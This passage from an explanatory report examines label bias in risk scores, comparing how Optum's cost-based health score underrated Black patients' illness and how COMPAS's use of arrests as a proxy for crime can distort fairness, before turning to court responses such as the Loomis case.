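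- Dickman, Gaffney and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Health Care Use Among Black and White Persons*, found that Black people's health spending in 2014 to 2019 was $992 a year lower than white people's, after adjusting for age and sex. Adjusting for income and insurance as well increased the gap to $1,251.
- Among the Medicare patients, the gap was smallest for the poorest people. It was about 4 percent for seniors who also had full Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 17 percent for those who had none.
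- *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* compared children on Medicaid, who have similar insurance and mostly low family incomes. Spending on Black children was $293 a year lower than on white children in similar health. Allowing for whether a child had a usual source of care reduced the gap only to $256.

The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because poorer people tend to be sicker, which raises their spending. Adjusting for income without adjusting for illness can therefore hide the effect of difficulty getting to a doctor. The studies also didn't measure barriers such as a long bus ride or an employer who refuses time off. Still, differences in income do not seem to account for most of the gap.

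*Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults* (Dean, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared medical spending in privileged and deprived areas. In the most privileged areas, which were mostly white and had high incomes, Black adults were less likely than white adults in similar health to have any medical spending, and those who had some spent 30 percent less. In the most deprived areas, Black adults with some spending spent 9 percent less, a difference that was not statistically significant. The survey included 212 white people in those areas, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31 percent less to 20 percent more. The evidence for a gap is stronger in the privileged areas, where it is hard to explain by a shortage of local clinics.

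The best evidence for a direct effect of race comes from an experiment in Oakland, California. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018) randomly assigned Black men to see either a Black or a non-Black male doctor. Before meeting the doctor, the two groups chose similar numbers of preventive services. Afterwards, the men who had seen a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, especially the invasive ones. Because the assignment was random, differences in income or transport cannot explain this. But the experiment covered only preventive care for men in one city, so it does not show how much of the total spending gap arises this way.

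Benjamin objects to how the researchers describe these causes. They wrote that something about Black patients' interactions with the health care system reduces their use of care, and they mentioned reduced trust. Benjamin attributes the reduced use to institutional and interpersonal racism, and thinks the issue is whether the medical industry deserves patients' trust. The dispute is partly about wording, since the researchers also list discrimination and doctors' biased perceptions, but it affects what counts as a remedy. If patients' attitudes were the problem, a hospital might try to persuade them to come in more often, but if Benjamin is right, the hospital itself has to change.

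Some of the gap could also reflect unnecessary treatment of white patients. Dickman and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of personal health spending goes to overtreatment. They calculate that this could explain around half of the racial difference, but only if all the overtreated patients were white. But other studies suggest that Black Medicare patients receive some low-value services more often than white patients do. Whether white patients receive too much care or Black patients too little, a score that predicts spending makes white patients look sicker relative to Black patients than they are.

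### Did doctors correct the score?

Doctors helped decide which patients to enrol, so they could have recommended those they knew were sicker than the score implied. If they had done this often, the bias in the score might have mattered less.

To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment that ignored everything except the score. Within each percentile, they enrolled the same proportion of patients as the hospital had, but chose them at random:

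| How patients were chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but even this may overstate the correction. The hospital enrolled patients in about 1,300 of the yearly records, so the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent is roughly 12 records and could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Another table in the paper gives the programme's Black share as 18.2 percent, which would mean doctors corrected none of the bias.

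The last column is more discouraging, because the people enrolled had about as many chronic conditions as a random selection would have had. They should have had more if doctors had been picking out patients who were sicker than their scores implied. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have nearly doubled that number and raised the Black share of enrollment by about eight percentage points, without changing the score.

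These figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules. Some doctors may have recommended the right patients and had them turned down. But the people who entered the programme were no sicker than those the algorithm's scores alone would have selected, and human review left the racial disparity almost unchanged.

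## Can a different prediction target remove the bias, and has the industry changed?

The health score was biased because of what it was trained to predict, so the obvious remedy is to train it to predict something else. When Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the hospital's records, the share of the highest-scoring patients who were Black nearly doubled. There is much less evidence that hospitals and insurers have made the same change.

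### Three labels for the same patients

The researchers trained three models on a random two-thirds of the records and tested them on the rest. None of the models used race, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Another predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year.

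For each model, the table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients accounted for 12 percent of the records. They were about 1.2 times as likely as white patients to reach the top group under the total-cost model, and about 2.7 times as likely under the chronic-condition model.

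When the prediction target changed from total costs to chronic conditions, the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less spending and two-fifths more chronic illness. Their share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7 to 18.2 percent. These costs come from emergency visits and hospital stays, which a care management programme can hope to reduce. Even a hospital that cared only about savings would probably do better with the avoidable-cost model, which also selects about 50 percent more Black patients than the total-cost model.

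Selecting patients with the chronic-condition model instead of the total-cost model gives Black patients 126 more of every 1,000 places. Because the number of places is fixed, white patients get 126 fewer.

Fitting a cost model to local patients did not reduce the bias. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group under the researchers' own cost model, compared with 17.7 percent under the commercial score.

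They also simulated filling the programme's places with the patients whose predicted health was worst. Of these patients, 29.2 percent were Black. The selected patients accounted for 7.6 percent of all active chronic conditions and 6.7 percent of all costs, compared with 3.3 and 2.9 percent for the patients the hospital enrolled. Selecting by predicted health would therefore have enrolled patients who were both sicker and more expensive to treat. The simulation did not apply eligibility rules, such as the exclusion of nursing home residents, so a real programme would gain less.

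These results show who would be selected under each label, but not whether Black and white patients with the same new score were equally ill, which is the test the commercial score failed.

### The manufacturer's trial

The score's manufacturer is Optum, which Healthcare Finance News describes as the business services arm of UnitedHealth Group. After the researchers contacted Optum, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

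The researchers and the company then kept the patients, inputs and training process the same but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias can be fixed without a new statistical technique.

Some of the excess would remain as long as cost has any weight in the label. Suppose again that a year's care costs $2,500 per condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. Under a cost label, Black patients need 25 percent more conditions than white patients to get the same score. If the label were half health and half cost, with every $2,500 counted as one condition, a Black patient with ten conditions would count as ten on health and eight on cost, or nine overall. Black patients would therefore still need 11 percent more conditions. To cut the excess by 84 percent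 in this example, health would have to make up about 80 percent of the label.

The trial is good evidence that the label caused most of the bias, since nothing else changed. But only the company holds the national data, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

In public, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database. It argued that the cost model is only one of many things that should guide patient selection, and that the doctor's expertise is the most important. The tool was meant to work that way, but at the hospital in the study, human review had hardly reduced the disparity.

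The researchers worked without pay on an improved label, which they hoped Optum would include in a future version of its product, Impact Pro. According to a 2019 press report on the blog Awesome Capital, Optum had not commented on whether it would do so. It is unclear whether hospitals ever received a version with the new label.

### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people in each of two groups have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 18 of the 20 in one group and only 14 in the other. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly will rate the second group as healthier. In that case, predicting diagnoses instead of costs would reduce the bias but not remove it.

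Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) accept this in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health care organisations and regulators from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. They argue that diagnoses and test results are far less biased than costs but not free of bias, because patients still have to seek care to get them. They advise comparing a score with as many measures of health as possible. The guide also lists scores that predict the onset of disease from insurers' diagnosis codes as having a high risk of bias, since the chance that a doctor records a code varies with insurance and with the hospital's billing. The same warning applies to the count of chronic conditions, which also comes from diagnosis codes.

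This objection weakens the case for the remedy more than it weakens the original finding. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients than among white patients, the true gap in health at a given score would be larger than the researchers measured.

One organisation that worked with the playbook team wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to patients with poorly controlled diabetes, including those who had not been diagnosed. The usual method treats anyone without a blood sugar test as if their result were low. The organisation instead trained a model only on patients who had taken the test, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the highest-risk people who had never been tested. In early results, the people the model picked out were disproportionately patients of colour and people in lower-income neighbourhoods.

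Training only on tested patients creates a selective labels problem like the one in research on judges, because untested people may differ in ways the records do not show. The kits are the best part of the plan because they would show whether the predictions were right.

### Need, benefit and savings

Choosing the sickest patients makes sense only if they gain the most from the programme. For example, extra nursing might reduce one patient's chance of a hospital stay from 60 to 55 percent, and another's from 30 to 15 percent. The second patient would benefit three times as much, but an algorithm trained to predict health would still rank the first higher because that patient is at greater risk.

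*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this choice for public programmes in general. It points out that benefit is much harder to estimate than risk and impossible to check against past data, because nobody observes the same person both with and without help. There can also be moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk even if others would gain more.

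Obermeyer and colleagues did not test which patients benefit from the care program. They adopted the health systems' assumption that patients with greater need benefit more, and thought any of their three labels could be defended as a measure of likely benefit. The blood test results in their study give some support to choosing more Black patients, since someone with severe, uncontrolled diabetes may gain a lot from better management. A hospital could test this by assigning some program places at random among eligible patients and seeing whose health improved. Without such a test, it is uncertain whether choosing patients by benefit would raise or lower the share who are Black.

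A hospital may also want to save money, which the researchers say makes predicting costs a reasonable choice. However, they say care management does not seem to reduce spending overall. It mainly prevents the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient with expensive treatment that no nurse could prevent will score highly on total cost, but enrolling them would save little. Predicting avoidable cost is therefore a better way to find savings. It also favours Black patients more than predicting total cost does, probably because they had nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients at this hospital.

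Some researchers now combine the two aims openly. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses a benefit score that is half chronic illness and half avoidable cost. The paper takes the logarithm of the cost, then puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Avoidable costs range from zero to $642,700, so the logarithm makes a large difference. A patient with $20,000 of avoidable costs would get 0.03 on the plain dollar scale but 0.74 on the logarithmic one. The equal weights reflect a choice about what the programme is for, which a hospital would have to make itself.

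### Other patients and other scores

The manufacturer's national data make it unlikely that the bias was limited to one hospital, and a public survey supports this conclusion. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, two IBM researchers trained a model to predict who would be in the most expensive tenth of the population the next year. It selected 6.8 percent of Black people and 10.7 percent of white people. The Black people it selected were sicker than the white people it selected. They had an average of 5.2 chronic conditions, compared with 4.9, and later spent about twice as many nights in hospital.

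The IBM researchers then tried to reduce the disparity without changing the label. They reweighted the training data so that high-cost Black people counted for more and high-cost white people for slightly less. The new model selected 11 percent of Black people and 9.9 percent of white people, and its accuracy fell only from about 73 to 71 percent. The gap in chronic conditions disappeared, but the selected Black people still spent more nights in hospital than the selected white people (2.3 compared with 1.4). This method could be useful to a hospital that cannot change the label. But the model received race as an input, so it could have evened out the selection rates partly by raising every Black person's score, whether or not the person was ill.

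The actuarial firm Milliman found no bias in two of its own cost-based models, which it sells for use with Medicare patients. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. In the top 3 percent of scores on one model, Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients had 21.7. On the other model, both groups had 22.1. When Rode and Leida redrew the first model's sample 10,000 times, the difference between the groups never exceeded 5 percent.

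They suggest that the models avoid bias because they do not use a patient's past costs and make little use of past procedures. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the IBM model also ignored past costs and was still biased. A more likely reason is that Milliman's sample lacked the spending gap. Black and white patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Black patients cost 7 percent more in the year the models predicted. A model that predicts cost can underrate Black patients in this way only if they cost less than white patients with the same recorded level of illness.

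It is harder to tell whether the patients were equally ill. Rode and Leida had no blood tests or other measures of severity, and they acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could be another source of bias. They also left out people with end-stage kidney disease, a very sick and expensive group. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that every cost-based score has the same disparity. The disparity may depend on the patients, the inputs and how the auditor counts illness.

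Scores that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days raise a similar problem. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) assessed four common ones in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. They object that a return to hospital measures use of care, which depends on insurance and access as well as need. None of the validation studies they found had compared the scores' performance for Black and white patients.

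*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* later compared error rates for Black and white patients in Maryland and Florida. For two of the models, most Maryland hospitals had a higher false positive rate for Black patients and a higher false negative rate for white patients. ProPublica found the same pattern in COMPAS, but a readmission flag could bring extra help, so the errors may have favoured Black patients. But the comparison used recorded readmissions, so it cannot show whether Black patients who needed hospital care failed to get it.

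### Finding the wrong label

Label bias is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*.

The playbook turns the method of the 2019 study into a procedure that an organisation can follow:

1. List every algorithm in use and make one senior person responsible for the list.
2. For each algorithm, write down what it should predict and what it actually predicts. Then plot the first against the score, separately for each group.
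3. If people with the same score have different needs, retrain the algorithm on a better label or stop using it.
4. Document new algorithms and repeat the checks regularly.

The hardest part is deciding what the algorithm should predict. The guide gives several examples where the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the one that matters. A clinic may want to know who will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments also include people who could not get there. Emergency departments want to see the most urgent patients first, but a common triage index partly measures how many resources a patient is likely to use.

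Obermeyer and colleagues tested that triage index with a large medical centre. Doctors and nurses listed the serious conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for these in patients' records. The index caught them much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The team concentrated on missed cases because a quick first assessment uses few resources, so a false alarm wastes little. Places in a care management programme, by contrast, are limited, so giving one to the wrong patient keeps someone else out.

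Retrained algorithms may serve a programme's purpose better, but they don't work better for patients who lose their places, contrary to the playbook's claim that they "just work better, for everyone".

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a newer tool that tries to find a bad label from a small sample. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct them. The more varied a group of patients is, the more examples the network needs to do this well. Among the patients a label marks as high-risk, AEquity estimates how many examples the network needs for Black patients and how many for white patients. If the numbers differ, the label probably selects different kinds of patients in the two groups.

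Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on 1,024 patients with the same three labels as the 2019 study. For total costs, the difference between Black and white high-risk patients was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group needed nearly 40 percent more examples than the other. The difference for avoidable costs was also significant. For chronic conditions, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so any difference was small. Among low-risk patients, the differences were significant under all three labels but smallest for chronic conditions.

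AEquity ranked the labels in the same order as the original study, using data from far fewer patients, which could make it a useful early warning. But it measures how varied the patients are, not how ill they are, and two groups could be equally varied while one was much sicker. It also ranks only the labels it is given, so it cannot replace a judgement about what the programme is for.

Another audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked for errors that cancel out. It sorted the 2019 study's synthetic patients into sets with similar predictors of illness and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic conditions. The audit detected no error overall, but the score underpredicted illness for the sickest third of the records and overpredicted it for the rest.

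Black patients were overrepresented in that third, and there was still a gap between Black and white patients within it. These two disparities need different remedies. Suppose a score misses one condition in every very sick patient and is right about everyone else. If 30 percent of Black patients and 15 percent of white patients are very sick, the average error is twice as large for Black patients, even though the score treats equally sick people alike. Better predictions for very sick patients would close that gap, but not necessarily a gap between equally sick Black and white patients.

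Retraining a model on health also makes it harder to audit. If the model learns to predict chronic conditions, a good match between its scores and those conditions no longer shows that it has found the patients in need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before use, therefore requires a measure of need that is independent of the training label and that a clinician would defend, and treats the result as provisional if none exists. For a model trained on diagnoses, blood tests could provide this measure, at least for the patients who have had them.

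Successful treatment can also mislead an audit. If someone's score gets them into a programme that keeps them well, the score will seem to have overstated their risk. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) address this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. They then search for poorly served groups that were not specified in advance, such as people with a particular combination of age and blood pressure.

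### What hospitals and insurers use now

Neher and Wolfson cite an estimate that 65 percent of American hospitals used tools based on prediction models in 2023. That figure includes tools used outside care management, and it does not measure how many programmes still rank patients by cost. In November 2026, Modenesi and colleagues still relied on the 2019 estimate of how many people such tools cover.

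Some organisations have examined their algorithms. The playbook's team worked with insurers including Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, and the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Milliman tested its Medicare models within a year of the original study. It also supplies separate scores for hospital and emergency care, and advises programmes to consider whether a patient's conditions are already under control and whether the patient has stable housing.

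Some newer models still predict cost. *Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* describes a 2024 model that predicts spending as well as hospital or emergency visits. Its developers checked for racial bias by comparing predicted visits and costs with the actual figures. Optum's score would probably have passed the cost check in 2019.

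## Can a score that predicts arrests well be biased about crime?

The health score was close to calibrated for cost, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were. COMPAS's defenders point out that it is roughly calibrated for arrests, but it could still fail in the same way. If police are more likely to arrest one group than another for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests well and still be wrong about who will offend.

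### Passing every test on arrests

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 40 people in each group will commit a crime within two years. Police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 30 of the 40 offenders in group A but only 15 of the 40 in group B. A score that predicts arrests perfectly would flag those 45 people and nobody else. Its predictive value for arrests would be 100 percent and its error rates zero in both groups, but it would miss 25 percent of the offenders in group A and 63 percent in group B. It would also flag twice as many people in group A as in group B, although the same number of people offend in both.

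No real score is perfect, but an imperfect one can have the same fault. In the next example, 60 of the 100 people in each group will offend. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B, and each person's score is their true chance of arrest:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 people with an 80% chance of offending | 20 arrests, score 40% | 10 arrests, score 20% |
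| 50 people with a 40% chance of offending | 10 arrests, score 20% | 5 arrests, score 10% |

This score is calibrated for arrests. Among people who score 20 percent, police arrest 10 out of 50 in each group. But people with that score in group B are twice as likely to offend as those in group A.

Because the arrest rates differ, the score cannot also have equal error rates for both groups, and an analyst might notice the difference. But the records would be the same whether group A commits more crime or only gets caught more often, so the analyst could not tell which is true.

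A score that leaves out race can still reflect racial differences in policing through its other inputs, especially past arrests. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. She recalled that a Black man's three past arrests suggested only that he had been living in the city, while a white man with the same record looked like "really bad news".

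### Drug arrests

Drug deals rarely have a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, compared arrests for delivering drugs in Seattle with evidence on who delivered them. Black people made up 64 percent of those arrested between January 1999 and April 2001, in a city that was about 8 percent Black.

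Beckett's *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (2004), an earlier report on the same data, gives more detail. Clients of the city's needle exchanges described 909 occasions on which someone supplied them with drugs. For heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine together, 14.5 percent of the suppliers were Black and 51 percent were white.

Setting 64 percent against 14.5 percent exaggerates the disparity, because the two figures cover different mixtures of drugs. About three-quarters of the arrests involved crack, compared with only 32 of the 909 deliveries in the survey. Heroin allows a fairer comparison:

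| | Share of heroin deliveries | Share of heroin arrests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black suppliers | 7.5% | 16% |
| White suppliers | 55% | 45% |

On these figures, a heroin delivery was about 2.6 times as likely to lead to an arrest if the supplier was Black. (The report says 2.8, apparently because it used rounded percentages.)

The police focus on crack contributed more to the overall disparity. Crack accounted for roughly a third of outdoor deals in serious drugs, and 79 percent of the people police arrested for delivering it were Black. Police also focused on outdoor markets and on racially mixed areas downtown. Beckett and colleagues found that neither crime rates nor residents' complaints explained these priorities.

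A defence lawyers' organisation commissioned the 2004 report for a court case. Fewer than half of the needle exchange clients completed the survey. Black clients were less likely to take part, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. The larger limitation is that the study covers only one city, as it was about 25 years ago.

National evidence also shows a racial gap in drug arrests. Mitchell and Caudy's *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (2015) found that Black and white people had similar chances of a drug arrest before age 17. By 27, the odds were 235 percent higher for Black people, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which attributes the difference to racial bias in law enforcement.

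### Violent crime

Arrests for serious violence should be a better guide to offending, because victims often report these crimes and police have less freedom to ignore them. In the United States, the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is also close to what victims describe. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that Black people accounted for 33 percent of arrests for nonfatal violent crime and 29 percent of the offenders victims described in a national survey. This gap is much smaller than the one in Seattle's drug arrests.

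Similar totals do not show that police are equally likely to arrest every offender. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The share that led to an arrest was:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
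| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was white, the opposite of the pattern for heroin in Seattle. Much of the difference comes from where the offenses occurred. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points.

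Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police might make fewer arrests in places like Memphis. Departments may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers also used a regression to try to isolate the effect of the offender's race, but the size and even the direction of the estimated effect changed with the victim's race and the area. They therefore warn against relying on a single estimate.

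If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a score trained on violent arrests would be more likely to understate than to exaggerate Black defendants' risk of violence relative to white defendants'. It would also understate the risk posed by people who commit crimes that seldom lead to arrest, such as rape.

The distortion should be smaller for people who offend often. If each assault has a 26 percent chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits five has a 78 percent chance of at least one arrest, assuming the chances are independent. If the chance per assault is 54 percent, that rises to 98 percent. Doubling the chance of arrest per assault therefore makes this person only about a quarter more likely to be labeled as arrested.

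These results are evidence against a large bias towards arresting Black people for violence, but they don't settle the question for COMPAS. Florida was not among the 16 states, the data leave out unreported crimes, and some of the people arrested may have been innocent.

### How much bias would change the verdict on COMPAS?

In the corrected Broward data, 55 percent of flagged Black defendants and 49 percent of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. If every arrest reflected a real crime and police caught flagged white offenders 89 percent as often as flagged Black offenders (49/55), the two groups would have offended equally often. If police caught flagged white offenders even less often than that, a COMPAS flag would overstate Black defendants' risk of offending relative to white defendants', even though it slightly understated their relative risk of arrest.

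In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested how different assumptions about arrest bias would affect conclusions drawn from two criminal justice datasets. They found that even small biases could call those conclusions into question.

The general COMPAS score is more prone to this problem than the violent one, because its label includes drug offences and other minor crimes. A bias of 11 percent against Black defendants seems quite possible for such a broad label, though nobody has measured it in Broward. For the violent score, the evidence gives little reason to expect a bias in that direction.

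### When leaving out a feature helps

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding an input can make a model worse when the label is a proxy. Developers often assume this can't happen, because the model can ignore useless inputs.

Suppose a model is trained to predict future arrests as a proxy for crime. It already uses some features, such as age and past arrests, and the developer is considering adding another, Z. If, among people who are alike on the existing features, Z rises with future arrests but falls with crime or is unrelated to it, the model will predict crime better without Z. The same is true if Z falls with future arrests but rises with crime or is unrelated to it.

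The reason is easiest to see in a model that adds a fixed weight, c, times Z. Let v be the variance of Z among people who are alike on the other features, and k its covariance with the true outcome among them, which is positive if the two rise together. Including Z then changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by:

c²v − 2ck

The first term is positive whenever the model uses Z. If Z rises with arrests, c is positive. If Z also falls as crime rises, k is negative, so the second term also adds to the error.

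The formula implies that including a feature can make predictions of crime worse even when crime and arrests both rise with it. The ratio k/v is how steeply crime rises with Z, and c is how steeply arrests rise with Z. Including Z makes predictions of crime worse whenever k/v is less than half of c.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two people who have the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer crimes to build up the same record there, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. But police are more likely to arrest that person again.

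Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Each of two neighbourhoods has 100 people who commit serious crimes every year and 100 who never do. In the heavily policed one, police arrest 80 percent of the offenders each year, and 40 percent of the others for trivial things. In the lightly policed one, the figures are 40 and 10 percent. Among people with an arrest last year:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
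| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 80 + 40 = 120 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| New arrest this year | (64 + 16)/120 = 67% | (16 + 1)/50 = 34% |
| Commit serious crimes | 80/120 = 67% | 40/50 = 80% |

A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will score these people at 67 and 34 percent, which ranks the two neighbourhoods the wrong way round for crime. A model without neighbourhood will give everyone 57 percent. That is too low for both neighbourhoods, but the mean squared error on crime falls from 0.27 to 0.23.

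The researchers then used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. One model predicted new arrests from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better if people in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the fuller model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from the records which assumption is true. The researchers defined heavily policed districts by their disproportionate number of arrests, so those districts might also have more crime.

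Many common risk scores already leave out location, so the theorem has limited practical use for them. Past arrests also reflect policing, but a developer could not use this rule to justify dropping them if people with more arrests do commit more crimes.

### The same test on patients

For health care, the researchers did not have to simulate the true outcome. They used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released and trained two models to predict future costs. The fuller model had 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, and demographics, including race. The simpler one kept only the 128 that described current health.

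The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The 128-predictor model found more of these high-need patients than the 150-predictor model, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect how easily a patient gets care. A model given only current health data has to rely more on illness, even though it is still trained to predict cost. This gives some support to Milliman's suggestion that its models avoided bias partly because they ignored past costs. But the test removed past costs and demographics together, so it does not show how much each removal contributed.

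### Why crime is harder to check than illness

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the health score against medical records, and a hospital can fill gaps in those records by testing more patients. Courts have no similar test to show whether a defendant committed crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato and colleagues cite an estimate that victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

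Victim surveys help researchers estimate how much crime each group commits, but they do not identify the offenders, so researchers cannot match the answers to offenders' risk scores. Some researchers follow people over time and ask them about their own offending. Most of these studies cover young people in a few places, so their results may not apply to adults elsewhere.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies whose outcomes depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. But a missed court date is a flawed label for flight, since, as Bao and colleagues point out, people also miss court because of work, transport or scheduling problems, which vary with race and class. Predicting only serious violent arrests would probably reduce label bias, but such arrests are so rare that most people flagged would not be arrested for one.

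### The Broward file as a benchmark

Computer scientists who invent a method for making predictions fairer usually test it on the same few datasets so that they can compare results. ProPublica's Broward file may be the most widely used, according to Barenstein. Many researchers who use it treat its arrest records as the truth. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), for example, calls them "ground truth".

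Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the COMPAS file as a general benchmark. A method that equalises error rates on arrests may leave error rates on crime unequal, or make them worse. The file has other faults. A pretrial score is meant to predict what happens before trial, but the file covers each person for two years, often past the end of their case. It also treats Hispanic as a race.

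Researchers who know little about courts can make stranger mistakes, such as treating a high-risk prediction as the result a defendant would want because the data file codes it as "positive". One of the paper's authors saw this several times in experiments while reviewing submissions to leading conferences.

The habit persists partly because reviewers at computer science conferences expect a new method to be compared with earlier ones on familiar data, and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. Bao and colleagues recommend using well-designed simulations to test methods in general, and collaborating with criminal justice researchers before making claims about courts.

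Their objection is mainly to researchers presenting a better result on the file as progress towards fairer justice. It applies less to work that uses the file to illustrate a mathematical point or to examine COMPAS itself.

The file can give misleading results even when it is used only as a technical test. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that each group's error rates varied radically between individual models trained on it, depending on chance features of the training. Averaging many models reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. When a method seems to make one model fairer, the improvement may therefore be due to chance.

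Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the file. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) used it only for a technical comparison with earlier work and warned that it contains no reliable ground truth. Other papers, such as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), still use it as a real-world case.

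## How have courts, regulators and lawmakers responded?

American courts have mostly let judges keep using scores like COMPAS, with some conditions. The official response to the health score led to a federal rule that is still in force. But since 2025 the federal government has been repealing regulations that prohibited unintended racial harm in programmes that receive federal money. Those regulations were the best suited to challenging either score.

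### The Loomis case

The leading case on COMPAS came from La Crosse County, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

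Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process for three reasons: he could not check its accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, it rated him by the behaviour of a group, and it took his sex into account. He made no claim about race. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

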